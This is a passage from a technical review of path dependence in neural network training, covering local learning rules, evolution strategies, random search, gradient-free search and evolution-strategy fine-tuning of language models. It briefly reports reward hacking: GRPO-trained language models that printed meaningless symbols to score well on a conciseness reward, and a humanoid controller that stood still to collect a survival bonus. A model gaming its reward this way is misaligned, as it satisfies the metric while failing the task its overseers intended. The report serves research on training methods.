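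*Supervised Training Rapidly Degrades Early Visual Cortex Alignment* compares backpropagation, FA, predictive coding and spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), in which a connection strengthens or weakens depending on which of its two cells fires first. Untrained networks had a correlation of about 0.09 to 0.10 with the early visual cortex. After training, the correlation fell to about 0.02 in backpropagation and FA networks, with little variation between seeds, and to about 0.06 in predictive coding and STDP networks, with more variation.

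*Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) used five seeds per rule. The spread between seeds in early visual areas was 0.001 to 0.006, while the gap between untrained and backpropagation networks in V1, the first of these areas, was 0.031. In the inferior temporal cortex, which helps to recognise objects, most of the rules' ranges overlapped, and the choice of test images added far more uncertainty than the seeds did.

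Networks can consistently resemble a brain to the same degree without resembling each other. If two networks each have a correlation of $r$ with the same brain data, their correlation with each other can be anything from $2r^2-1$ to 1. For $r=0.06$, that is from −0.99 to 1. The low variance of FA networks in these studies is therefore compatible with either high or low path dependence. Researchers who have already trained several seeds could settle the matter with little extra work by correlating the tables of two seeds directly.

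The studies also disagree about which rule resembles the brain most. *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training* (2026) reports that, at high accuracy and averaged over three runs, recurrent networks trained with a nonlinear variant of DFA were closer than BPTT networks to recordings from the prefrontal cortex. In *Towards Biologically Plausible Computing* (2024), predictive coding was most similar to brain data, and backpropagation was by far the most accurate. A convolutional network trained with forward-forward, which replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass on false examples, failed to converge. These comparisons between rules don't measure how much the outcome depends on a run's history.

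### Connectivity and the other local rules

It is unclear whether local rules produce linearly connected networks. One search of arXiv for linear mode connectivity under feedback alignment, predictive coding, equilibrium propagation or forward-forward returned six papers, none of which tested a local rule. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that linear connectivity typically needs either shared early training or a reordering of units. Shared feedback matrices might be a third route, and four pairings of DFA runs would test it:

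| Initial weights | Feedback matrices | Data order | Similarity expected before matching units |
|---|---|---|---|
| different | same | different | high, as in the ten-run test |
| same | different | same | low, apart from traces of the initial weights |
| different | different | different | close to zero |
| same | same | different | high |

For each pairing, the experimenter would measure the error barrier before and after matching units, and how often the networks disagree on unfamiliar inputs. The control would be backpropagation networks of the same size, with their units also matched. Fully connected networks are the natural choice because DFA fails to train ordinary convolutional ones. Refinetti and colleagues attribute this failure to convolutional layers reusing a few weights across the whole image, which leaves them too little freedom to align with the feedback.

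Most of the other local rules have no fixed random matrix to distinguish their units. In their standard forms, predictive coding and equilibrium propagation use the same connections in both directions, so their hidden units should be as interchangeable as they are under backpropagation. Comparing networks trained from different seeds would therefore require matching their units first.

For Hebbian learning, Oja's rule allows a more specific prediction. If $C$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, the average update to a single unit's weights is

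$$\Delta w=\eta\,\big(Cw-(w^{\top}Cw)\,w\big)$$

Under Oja's rule, the average weight change is zero when $w$ is a unit-length eigenvector of the input covariance matrix $C$, and the only stable solutions lie along the direction in which the inputs vary most. Nearly every initialization therefore leads to the same solution, except that its sign depends on the seed. But if two directions tie for the largest variance, the unit can settle on any unit-length combination of them, depending on the initial weights. Path dependence under this rule should therefore depend strongly on the data. A simple test would be to train the unit from many seeds on datasets whose two highest-variance directions are progressively closer in variance.

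### Early deficits under feedback alignment

Feedback alignment should also weaken the competition that produces critical periods in the linear model of Kleinman and colleagues, where blocking one of two pathways early lets the other take over a feature. Take one unit per layer, feedback weights of 1 and small initial weights that make the conserved constants of FA zero. A pathway with two layers then supplies

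$$K=\tfrac12 w_1^3$$

where $w_1$ is its first weight. Under FA, the first weights of both pathways grow at the same rate, whatever each pathway has already learned. A head start is a fixed difference in $w_1$, and it matters less as both weights grow.

In the earlier example, where pathway A got a tenfold head start, gradient flow left pathway B with 9% of the feature in a two-layer network and about 0.2% in a four-layer one. From the same starting values, FA left B with 39% and 16%. Depth still makes the early block more harmful under FA, but much less than under gradient flow.

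This calculation covers competition between pathways, not the loss of accuracy that Achille and colleagues observed after training on blurred images. They also found this loss in a fully connected network, so one could repeat their experiment with DFA, training on blurred images for different lengths of time and then on sharp ones for the same number of epochs. Backpropagation networks recovered fully from an early period of swapped labels, but Refinetti and colleagues found that shuffled labels delay alignment, because the network at first gives every class the same probability. Under DFA, an early period of bad labels might therefore delay when the lower layers start receiving a useful error signal, and a separate experiment could test whether they catch up.

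## Experiments with evolutionary and zeroth-order training from scratch

In theory, an evolution strategy (ES) with small perturbations is gradient descent with a lot of added noise. Experiments can show whether this holds for real networks, how much trained networks differ when only the seed changes, and whether a search that never uses a gradient finds the same kind of solution as SGD.

### How closely ES follows the gradient

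Zhang, Clune and Stanley (2017), in *On the Relationship Between the OpenAI Evolution Strategy and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, compared the two methods on MNIST with a network of 3,274,634 weights. At each step they estimated the gradient on a batch of 50 images with the evolution strategy and updated the weights with the estimate. As a reference, they also computed the exact gradient for the same batch at the same weights, and measured its correlation with the estimate across all the weights.

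With 10,000 perturbed copies per step, the correlation averaged 3.9% and barely changed over 2,000 steps. By comparison, the exact gradients of two random batches had a correlation of 39%. ES still reached 96.99% accuracy, against 98.69% for SGD after the same number of steps. ES needed about 274,000 copies to raise the correlation to 20%.

The earlier formula for the random error of ES explains these figures. With $n$ independent noise vectors and $d$ weights, it implies a correlation of about

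$$\rho\approx\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(d+1)/n}}$$

with the true gradient. For 10,000 and 274,000 independent vectors this gives 5.5% and 28%, which is too high. But Salimans and colleagues test each noise vector together with its negative, which halves the number of independent vectors. If Zhang and colleagues did the same, the formula gives 3.9% and 20%, matching both measurements. At this perturbation size ($\sigma=0.002$), the smoothing that distinguishes an ideal ES from gradient descent therefore left no visible trace in the correlation.

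Even such poor estimates add up over many steps. If the gradient stayed the same for 655 steps, the sum of the updates would have a correlation of about 0.71 with the gradient.

Zhang and colleagues also built a cheap stand-in for ES by adding random noise to the exact gradient until the correlation was the same. Given the same sequence of batches, its accuracy curve was almost identical to that of ES, including the small ups and downs. They used the stand-in to predict the result of longer training, with 20 runs of 40,000 steps for each setting:

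| Method | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | 99.11% | 0.10 points |
| Stand-in for ES, 20% correlation | 98.99% | 0.11 points |
| Stand-in for ES, 4% correlation | 98.39% | 0.13 points |

The extra noise lowered the accuracy slightly and hardly changed its spread, so the noise of ES adds little run-to-run variability in the score on this easy task. The networks may still differ in other ways.

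### Does ES share SGD's path?

Even a high correlation would not guarantee that ES and SGD end in the same basin. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight at the start was enough to separate two runs of an image classifier with identical batches, and the error in an ES update is far larger than a change to one weight. An ES run and an SGD run from the same initial weights should usually separate, as two SGD runs with different batches do. MNIST may be an exception, because Frankle and colleagues found that copies of the small network LeNet stayed connected even when they split at the first step.

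ES can still be heading for the same kind of solution as SGD when the correlation is low. As long as the perturbations are small, its average direction is still the gradient, and the match between ES and noisy SGD suggests that the two learn in much the same way. A low correlation means a noisier path, but the surface that ES follows depends on the size of the perturbations. Zhang and colleagues point out that noisy reinforcement-learning tasks would probably need a larger $\sigma$, and that ES then begins to optimise the average performance of the perturbed networks instead of the performance of the central network. Their MNIST result would then be a poor guide to where ES ends up.

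The noise should also erase the initial values of some weights. Zhang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.001, so a weight that receives only random updates moves about 0.001 per step in a random direction and drifts about 0.2 over 40,000 steps. That is 100 times the size of the perturbations, and probably enough to blur the initial values of weights that hardly affect the loss.

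Unlike SGD, ES does not need shared batches. When Zhang and colleagues scored each perturbed copy on its own random sample of the training images, accuracy after 2,000 steps rose from 96.99% to 97.44%, and the learning curve was smoother than SGD's. Such a run has no data order in the usual sense, so an experimenter could study the effect of the perturbation noise almost in isolation. With this version and a smaller network of 28,938 weights, they reached 99% accuracy using 50,000 copies per step. With 10,000 copies, accuracy stalled at about 98.7%, even with twice as many steps.

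None of these measurements compares the weights of the finished networks. A direct test would adapt the copying experiment of Frankle and colleagues by training one copy with SGD and the other with ES, then measuring the error barrier between them. Repeating the test with two ES copies would show whether ES settles into a basin later than SGD, as one might expect from its greater noise.

### One hundred seeds of random search

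Runs have much more room to differ when the task is moving a simulated body than when it is classifying MNIST digits, where accuracy varies little, because many gaits can earn a good reward. In *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, Mania, Guy and Recht (2018) trained controllers for six simulated bodies in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their method, augmented random search, is a close relative of ES that tests each random change to the weights in both directions and moves the weights according to the difference in reward. It also divides each step by the standard deviation of the rewards, rescales the inputs on the harder tasks, and in some versions ignores the least promising directions.

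The controllers were linear, with a single matrix turning the body's state into its next action. This makes the study unusually clean evidence on path dependence. The matrix started at zero in every run, so runs with different seeds could differ only through the random perturbations and chance events in the simulator. The controllers also had no hidden units, so two of them could not be the same solution with the units reordered.

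Mania and colleagues tuned the settings on three seeds and then ran each task with 100 new seeds. The search succeeded on about 70% of seeds for every task except Walker2d, a two-legged walker, where it succeeded on only 20%. The usual practice of testing three seeds can be misleading at either rate. At a 70% success rate, all three seeds succeed about a third of the time, and at 20%, all three fail about half of the time.

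They distinguish two reasons for a poor result. On some seeds, the search finds a good controller if it runs for long enough. On others, it settles on a locally optimal behaviour, which small changes to the weights cannot improve. The simulated humanoid learned to hop on one leg, walk backwards or move in a swirl, and these gaits appeared on the seeds that trained slowly. Only the locally optimal outcomes show path dependence in the finished model, since a slow seed may later reach the same result as a faster one. Poor results at a fixed training budget can include both kinds.

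The time that the humanoid needed to reach an average reward of 6,000 shows how large the differences in speed were. The table gives percentiles over the 100 seeds on three computers:

| Computer | 10th percentile | 25th | 50th | 75th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 processors | 10 minutes | 13 | 21 | 45 |
| 18 processors, newer type | 16 minutes | 23 | 41 | 96 |
| 18 processors, older type | 21 minutes | 28 | 57 | 144 |

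On the fastest computer, one seed in ten reached the target within 10 minutes, but a quarter needed more than 45 minutes or never reached it. If an experimenter stopped every run after 21 minutes, half would count as failures, although at least 25 of those would have reached the target within the next 24 minutes.

HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged running body, was the least sensitive to both the seed and the method's settings. Mania and colleagues note that researchers had tested the seed sensitivity of soft actor-critic, a gradient-based method, only on this task. A learner can therefore look robust on one task and still be highly variable on another.

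Mania and colleagues also steered the search by changing the reward. The standard reward for the humanoid includes 5 points for each step in which it does not fall. With this bonus, the search found controllers that stood still for 1,000 steps, earning nearly 5,000 points. Without it, the search found controllers that walked. The bonus was removed for the whole run, so the result doesn't show whether removing it only early in training would have been enough.

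It is hard to tell from this study whether random search is more path dependent than gradient-based learning. Mania and colleagues cite earlier work that found several gaits for humanoid bodies, and other studies that found large differences between runs of gradient-based methods with different random seeds. The variety of gaits may come mostly from the task.

### Populations as many starting points

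Evolutionary methods that keep a population can be less dependent on the seed because they begin from many points. In *Neuro-GOMEA*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Everse (2022) compared gradient descent with two evolutionary algorithms, GOMEA and BIPOP-CMA-ES. He trained small networks on the XOR problem, which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is 1, and on versions with up to six inputs. GOMEA copies values into a network from other members of its population and normally keeps them only if they improve the network. BIPOP-CMA-ES repeatedly samples new networks around a moving centre and learns in which directions to spread them.

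With two inputs and two hidden $\max(0,\cdot)$ units, gradient descent solved the problem from only about 35% of initial weights, while both evolutionary algorithms always solved it. Gradient descent also always solved it when Everse restarted it from new random weights whenever it got stuck. The population therefore reduced the variability much as repeated attempts would, and evolution did not need a special way to escape a bad start.

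The scale of the initial weights had opposite effects on GOMEA and gradient descent. With S-shaped units and six inputs, GOMEA usually ended with a loss of about 0.25, the loss of a network that always outputs 0.5. Drawing the initial weights from a range about 11 times as wide made GOMEA much more successful and gradient descent less successful.

### Searches that have no path

Guess-and-check draws all of a network's weights at random, tests whether the network gets every training example right, and draws them all again if it does not. Earlier draws have no effect on the network it finally accepts, so the only way to influence the result is to change the distribution from which it draws the weights.

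Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, used this method to test the common belief that networks generalise (perform well on new examples) because SGD is biased towards good solutions. They proposed instead that solutions that generalise may occupy far more of the space of weights than solutions that only fit the training examples, so almost any search would find one.

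Guess-and-check quickly becomes impractical as the number of examples grows. Random guessing would label 16 examples from two classes correctly once in 65,536 attempts, and 100 examples from ten classes once in $10^{100}$. Random networks do better on real images, but the number of attempts needed still rises steeply. Chiang and colleagues therefore used guess-and-check on 16 MNIST images from two classes, and two other gradient-free methods on 100 to 1,000 images from all ten classes of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Pattern search changes one weight at a time, and random greedy search tries random changes around the best network so far. They also tested pattern search on a larger image classifier with five examples per class.

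In these small-data tests, the gradient-free methods of Chiang and colleagues reached test accuracy comparable to SGD's. Wider networks found by guessing were also more accurate, as is often the case with SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* reports a similar pattern for VGG13, a larger image classifier, trained with eleven gradient methods and two others. The trained networks differed in accuracy, but all generalised far better than a linear model.

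If discarding the training path barely changes accuracy, the path cannot be what makes small networks generalise. This is good evidence that average performance on familiar kinds of input depends little on the path, but much weaker evidence that different runs give the same answers. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time can disagree on up to 20% of inputs, and the BERT copies of McCoy and colleagues had nearly equal scores but behaved very differently on unfamiliar sentences. Guess-and-check may even vary a lot from run to run, because many different networks fit 16 images and each run samples one of them independently.

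Pattern search and greedy search also provide less support for the volume explanation than guess-and-check does, because both follow a path, improving an existing network step by step. Their success shows that gradients are unnecessary in these tests, but not that an arbitrary solution that fits the training data would do as well.

### How far the volume argument extends

Theorists have since studied networks too large for anyone to find by guessing. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, consider a learner that picks uniformly at random among all weight settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data. Suppose that a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could produce the correct answers, and that the learner searches networks of width $W$ and depth $D$. They prove that with $n$ examples the probability of a wrong answer on a new input is, with high probability, at most of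 the order of

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

leaving out logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the number of inputs and outputs. If the small network has width 10 and depth 3, and the large one has width 1,000 and depth 10, the numerator is 300,000, while the large network has about 9 million weights. The number of examples needed grows with the width of the large network, whereas the number of weights grows with the square of the width.

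The proof fits the small network inside the large one. With enough examples, the many ways of doing this, together with slight variations of each, fill far more volume than the solutions that generalise badly. Most earlier proofs required weights restricted to a fixed set of values, and Madhow and Wang extend the argument to continuous weights.

The theorem's guarantee covers only new inputs from the same source as the training data. Its proof relies on an enormous number of different weight settings computing nearly the same function, so a learner could satisfy the theorem and still produce a network with a different internal layout on every run.

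Whether SGD resembles this random learner depends on the network. Mingard (2025), in the Oxford thesis *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, finds that in wide networks SGD and similar optimisers approximate Bayesian inference. Under this approximation, the chance of reaching a function depends on how often random initial weights produce it and how well it fits the data. The approximation breaks down when networks substantially change their internal features during training, and the choice of optimiser could then matter more. Mingard also finds that a larger spread of initial weights can weaken the bias towards simple functions and lead to poor generalisation, so even a learner without a training path depends on the weight scale the experimenter chooses.

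Like the volume explanation, the bound in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) leaves out the optimiser. It depends on the training error and on how far the finished network can be compressed. Two networks can have the same bound even if their internals have nothing in common.

### The same image from differently organised networks

In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) examine the networks' internals directly. Each network generates a single image by taking the coordinates of a point and outputting its colour, so one can also display the output of any hidden unit as an image.

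The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and the program bred new ones from them by mutation and crossover. The researchers call this search open-ended because no one set the final image as a goal in advance. They then trained networks with SGD to reproduce the same images. The outputs matched, but the hidden units were organised very differently.

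Kumar and colleagues describe the SGD networks as fractured, meaning that the information about a single idea is split into disconnected pieces, and entangled, meaning that behaviours that ought to be independent affect each other. For example, two networks might draw the same symmetrical face. One computes the distance from the centre line and uses it to draw both eyes, so changing one weight alters both eyes together. The other draws each eye with separate units that also contribute to the chin, so changing one weight distorts one eye and the chin. The evolved networks were much more like the first network.

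Comparing the hidden units' pictures avoids two problems that affected earlier comparisons of weights. Reordering the units changes only the order of their pictures, and rescaling a unit changes only its picture's contrast. The differences are therefore real differences in how the networks build the image, but they appear in the output only when someone changes a weight. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains in causal terms that two representations can agree on everything an observer sees and still respond differently to an intervention.

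The experiment is much less informative about why the networks differ. The evolved networks had a different learning method, no fixed target, a history of intermediate images and human judges. Kumar and colleagues themselves link the fractured structure to training for a specific objective, which typically involves SGD. An evolutionary method with a fixed target might produce it too. Two further groups of networks would help to separate these causes:

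| Learning method | Fixed target image | Sequence of intermediate images |
|---|---|---|
| SGD | the SGD networks of Kumar and colleagues | SGD trained on each image in the evolved network's ancestry, in order |
| Evolution | evolution towards the finished image | the Picbreeder networks |

If SGD produced well-organised networks when it followed the evolved sequence, the training history would explain their organisation, a striking case of path dependence. If evolution towards the finished image produced fractured networks, the fixed target would be a more likely cause of the fracturing than the gradient.

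There are other reasons to be cautious about the comparison. Visitors to Picbreeder selected images over many generations and may have favoured networks whose images varied in sensible ways. The researchers chose a few striking images from a large collection. Networks that memorise a single picture may not represent models that learn from millions of examples. The comparison also does not measure variability within either method, because no one can rerun the evolution of a Picbreeder image with the same visitors and a new seed.

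### Crossover and competing conventions

Unlike SGD, evolution can use crossover, which directly exposes the effects of permutation symmetry. Researchers who evolve networks have long known that crossing two good parents often produces bad offspring. They call this the competing conventions problem because two networks can use different hidden units for the same job.

The XOR networks in Everse's thesis provide a small example. Parent A has two hidden units and one output:

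$$h_1=\max(0,\,1-x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2-1),\quad y=1-h_1-h_2$$

Parent A's first hidden unit responds only when both inputs are 0, and its second only when both are 1. Parent B is the same network with the two units swapped, so both solve the problem exactly. Averaging their weights makes the input to every hidden unit zero, so the child always outputs 1. Another kind of crossover takes the first hidden unit from A and the second from B, which gives the child two copies of the same unit.

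| Inputs | Correct output | Either parent | Averaged child | Child with one unit from each parent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two parents are very unlikely to order their hidden units the same way by chance, since even ten units have about 3.6 million orderings. If two large parents have the same features in unrelated orders, and the child takes each unit from either parent with equal probability, about a quarter of the features will be missing and another quarter will appear twice.

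One solution is to make every network order its hidden units the same way. Everse added a penalty whenever a hidden unit had a larger bias (the constant in its input) than a later unit. In the example, parent A has biases of 1 and −1 and receives a penalty of 3,000, while parent B receives none. The penalty raised success rates in only a limited number of cases. Bias is a crude way to identify units, since two units with different functions may have almost equal biases.

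A more precise solution is to align the parents before crossing them. The matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues would pair A's first unit with B's second. Swapping B's units to match makes the parents identical, so any child is identical to them too. Matching doesn't always remove the barrier between independently trained networks, so alignment may only reduce the damage from crossover.

NEAT, the genetic algorithm behind Picbreeder, uses the networks' history instead. It numbers each new connection when a mutation first creates it, and aligns two parents by these numbers. This works because the parents have common ancestors. For the same reason, crossover should do less harm within one old population than between separate ones.

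Everse measured how often each algorithm solved the problem. He did not test whether solutions from separate populations were linearly connected, but his networks are small enough to try every ordering of up to eight hidden units (40,320 orderings). The controllers of Mania and colleagues would be even easier to compare because they have no hidden units to match. An experimenter could include each run's input scaling in its weights, then measure the reward along the line between a controller that hops and one that walks backwards. If the reward collapsed partway, differences in the order of hidden units could not be the cause.

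## Experiments on pretrained language models

The gradient-free learners discussed so far had at most a few million weights, which started at random values or zero. Since 2025, researchers have also applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of weights, pretrained with backpropagation. Separate runs from the same pretrained model reach very similar rewards. This may not mean that path dependence is low, because the shared starting point could explain much of the agreement, and the weights of separate runs probably move in almost unrelated directions.

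### Fine-tuning with thirty copies

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned every weight of language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. Their program uses a plain form of ES, with $N=30$ perturbed copies per step and noise of size $\sigma=0.001$. Every copy answers the same prompts, always choosing the likeliest next word, so the copies' answers differ only because their weights do. The program then rescales the 30 rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and updates the model by

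$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n\,\epsilon_n$$

where $R_n$ is the rescaled reward of copy $n$, $\epsilon_n$ is its noise vector and the learning rate $\alpha$ is 0.0005. Qiu and colleagues deliberately left out common refinements, such as the Adam optimiser and testing each noise vector together with its negative.

They compared this method with reinforcement learning, the usual way to fine-tune a language model on a reward. In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the model writes several answers to a prompt, picking words at random according to its probabilities. Backpropagation then makes the words in the better answers more likely.

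In the Countdown task, a model has to combine given numbers into an equation that reaches a target, such as 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3. With the same settings throughout, ES scored higher than all the reinforcement-learning methods on all seven models. It raised the accuracy of the 3-billion-weight Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while the best competitor reached 43.8%. One accuracy figure per model doesn't show how much results vary between seeds, but a second task provides some evidence on that.

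### Seed statistics from the conciseness task

For the second task, Qiu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-weight Qwen model to give short answers. The reward was the negative difference in length between the model's answer and the shortest correct one. They trained on only two prompts, one of which was "Solve: 3 + 5 =", and tested on eight others with 20 answers each. They ran each setting for 1,000 steps with four different seeds.

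They also measured how far each model had moved from the original, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is zero when two models give every next word the same probability, and grows as their probabilities differ. GRPO can include a penalty on this divergence, with strength $\beta$, but ES had no such penalty. The table gives means and standard deviations over the runs, with rewards rescaled so that 1 is the best possible.

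| Method | Reward | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|---|
| ES, $\sigma=0.001$ | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 |
| ES, $\sigma=0.0015$ | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0$ (some reward hacking) | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.01$ (some reward hacking) | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.0167$ | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 |
| GRPO, $\beta=0.0464$ | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 |

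One unit of the rescaled reward corresponds to 2,000 characters, so the standard deviation of average answer length across runs was about 8 or 16 characters for ES, depending on the setting, and 76 to 124 characters for GRPO. The average GRPO figure is about 9 times the average ES figure, and the smallest GRPO figure is less than 5 times the largest ES figure. Qiu and colleagues describe GRPO's standard deviation as 15.5 times higher, which is the ratio of the largest GRPO figure to the smallest ES figure.

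The gap between ES and GRPO in how much KL divergence varied across runs is smaller when measured relative to the mean. The standard deviation was 26% to 35% of the mean for ES and 51% to 86% for GRPO. Two ES runs with nearly equal rewards could therefore still differ noticeably in how far they moved from the original model's behaviour.

### What four runs can establish

Four runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the rewards are normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval extends from about 0.6 to 3.7 times the estimate. Four runs are also likely to miss a rare outcome. If all four end the same way, another outcome could still occur in up to about 53% of runs, with 95% confidence.

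Qiu and colleagues may have made GRPO look less stable than it usually is by including only settings with a mean reward above 0.85. GRPO reached such rewards only with a high learning rate and a weak penalty, a combination that they note often breaks the model. A comparison at lower rewards might show a smaller gap in stability.

Qiu and colleagues also left some models out of their statistics, which may have hidden some of GRPO's variability. With $\beta$ at 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes hacked the reward, meaning that it scored well without doing what the researchers wanted. Its answers were short but consisted of meaningless symbols. The excluded models are important evidence about path dependence, because a model that answers questions and one that prints symbols differ far more than their rewards do. ES never hacked the reward in these experiments.

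The comparison is also with reinforcement learning, whereas most research on path dependence concerns supervised SGD. GRPO randomly samples every word of every answer, while ES draws its noise once for each copy of the model. Qiu and colleagues think this difference makes ES more stable. Supervised SGD doesn't sample answers, so it might vary as little between seeds as ES does, or less.

Finally, similar rewards and KL divergences don't show that the ES models behave alike on other inputs, just as similar test scores didn't show this for McCoy and colleagues' BERT copies. The KL divergence measures how far each ES model moved from the original on eight simple questions, and two models can move equally far in different directions.

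### How far the weights drift

The ES update shows why runs can agree in reward while their weights move apart. Consider a weight that has no effect on the reward. Its noise is independent of the rewards, so each update moves it at random. The squares of the 30 rescaled rewards add up to 30, so the standard deviation of the movement in one step is

$$\frac{\alpha}{N}\sqrt{\sum_{n=1}^{N}R_n^2}=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt N}=\frac{0.0005}{\sqrt{30}}\approx 0.00009$$

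Over 1,000 steps, the random movements add up to about $0.00009\times\sqrt{1000}\approx 0.003$, which is three times the size of the noise that ES adds to each copy. With the larger of the two ES settings in the table, which has a learning rate of 0.00075, the drift is about 0.004.

By the same calculation, little of the total change improves the reward. On average, one update equals $\alpha$ times the vector of correlations between each weight's noise and the reward. If the noise is independent for every weight, the squares of these correlations add up to at most 1, so the consistent part of an update has a length of at most 0.0005. Over 1,000 updates, the consistent part has a length of at most 0.5, while the random part has a length of $0.0029\times\sqrt{7\times10^9}$, or about 240, in a model with 7 billion weights.

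The weight changes from two runs with different seeds would therefore have a cosine similarity of at most about four millionths. The complete weight vectors would still be similar, because both contain the same pretrained weights. If a typical pretrained weight is about 0.02 in size, their cosine similarity is about 0.98. Refinetti and colleagues compared complete weight vectors in their ten-run test of direct feedback alignment, but here an experimenter would have to subtract the pretrained weights first.

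Qiu and colleagues found some direct support for this calculation. They compared the sizes of the weight changes with those of a random walk, and for most models the two distributions were almost the same, even though accuracy had improved greatly. But the 7-billion-weight model trained for conciseness had more small changes than a random walk would produce, so the figure of 0.003 may be too high for that experiment, which is the one with the seed statistics.

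They suggest that large models store their abilities redundantly, so many tiny changes are enough. Rounding is another possible reason for the small changes. Computers store model weights with limited precision, so an update much smaller than the gap between two storable values can disappear. Cognizant AI Lab's *What Evolution Strategies for LLM Fine-Tuning Unlocked* (2026) describes this problem in quantised models, whose weights can take only a few values. The lab, where Qiu works, developed a version of ES that tracks the accumulated error so that small updates aren't lost.

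The noise in Qiu and colleagues' program is also not fully independent, because the program resets its random number generator to the same seed for each layer. This doesn't change how far a single weight drifts. It could raise the 0.5 limit on the consistent part, though not to anywhere near 240.

### Steep and flat directions

It is surprising that 30 copies are enough, because for a model with 7 billion weights, the formula that explained the results of Zhang and colleagues gives a correlation of only 0.0065% between the ES update and the true gradient. *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* (Liang, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the reward depends strongly on only a few directions in weight space. If so, many random perturbations have a useful component along these directions, and adding weights to the model doesn't make the search much harder.

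They support this with a pattern that they saw in both ES and GRPO. When they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-weight model on 100 school mathematics problems with fixed settings, the reward rose quickly, reached a peak and then fell. Smaller populations, which make ES updates noisier, changed both the time of the peak and the depth of the fall. To explain the pattern, they use a model in which the reward is a smooth hill. Along one direction with curvature $\lambda$, the distance $x$ from the top changes as

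$$x_{t+1}=(1-\alpha\lambda)\,x_t+\alpha\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt N}\,z_t$$

where $z_t$ is fresh random noise and $\sigma$ sets its strength. The first term pulls the model towards the top and the second pushes it about at random. After many steps, the two balance, and the average squared distance is about $\alpha\sigma^2/(2N\lambda)$. The reward lost along a direction is $\tfrac12\lambda x^2$, so the average loss is

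$$\frac{\alpha\sigma^2}{4N}$$

in every direction, whether the hill is steep or nearly flat there. But the noise needs about $1/(2\alpha\lambda)$ steps to build up, which is much longer in the flat directions. In one of Liang and colleagues' simulations, 16 directions have a curvature of 1 and 112 have a curvature of 0.05. The steep directions produce the early gain. The flat ones take 20 times as long to fill with noise, but they eventually account for seven eighths of the loss.

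Stopping time is therefore part of the training history that researchers have to control for when they compare runs. Qiu and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-weight mathematics model with ES and published three checkpoints from different points in training. These scored 20.0%, 33.3% and 20.0% on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition. The difference of four problems could be chance, and the researchers chose the checkpoints by their benchmark scores, so these results don't show whether stopping time made a difference.

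The hill model also predicts which early interventions last. If $\alpha\lambda$ is 0.05, half of a push disappears within about 14 steps. If it is 0.0005, half remains after nearly 1,400 steps, which is longer than the conciseness run. Fine-tuning therefore quickly removes disturbances that affect the reward and keeps those that don't. A direction that is flat for one task may be steep for another, so the lasting effects of an early intervention are most likely to show up in abilities that the reward doesn't measure.

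The model has only one maximum, so it can't show two runs reaching different solutions. Liang and colleagues also use the behaviour of training to infer that there are few steep directions, without measuring the curvature directly.

Random drift should usually do little harm to any one ability. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026), a paper on how fine-tuning damages a model's safety training, proves that a fine-tuning update in a random direction is extremely unlikely to overlap much with an ability that depends on only a few directions. However, the paper reports that real fine-tuning systematically violates this prediction. ES may come closer to it, since most of an ES update is random, but ES also drifts a long way in total. If thousands of directions each contribute a little damage, the total will be about the same in every run, although the particular mistakes will differ.

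### Neural thickets

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, studied random changes to pretrained models directly. They define the solution density as the probability that a random perturbation improves the model's score $s$ by at least a margin $m$:

$$\delta(m)=\mathbb{P}_{\epsilon\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2I)}\big[s(\theta+\epsilon)\ge s(\theta)+m\big]$$

Gan and Isola applied random perturbations of size $\sigma=0.005$ to Qwen models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. They found that the density of perturbations that improved a model rose steadily with its size, for several margins of improvement, including a gain of 5 percentage points in accuracy. Almost every perturbation made the small models worse, but the large models had many better versions nearby, which Gan and Isola call a thicket.

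The density of good perturbations determines whether guessing is practical. If one perturbation in 10,000 is good enough, there is about a 61% chance that 5,000 guesses will all fail. If one in 100 is good enough, the chance that even 500 guesses will all fail is less than 1%.

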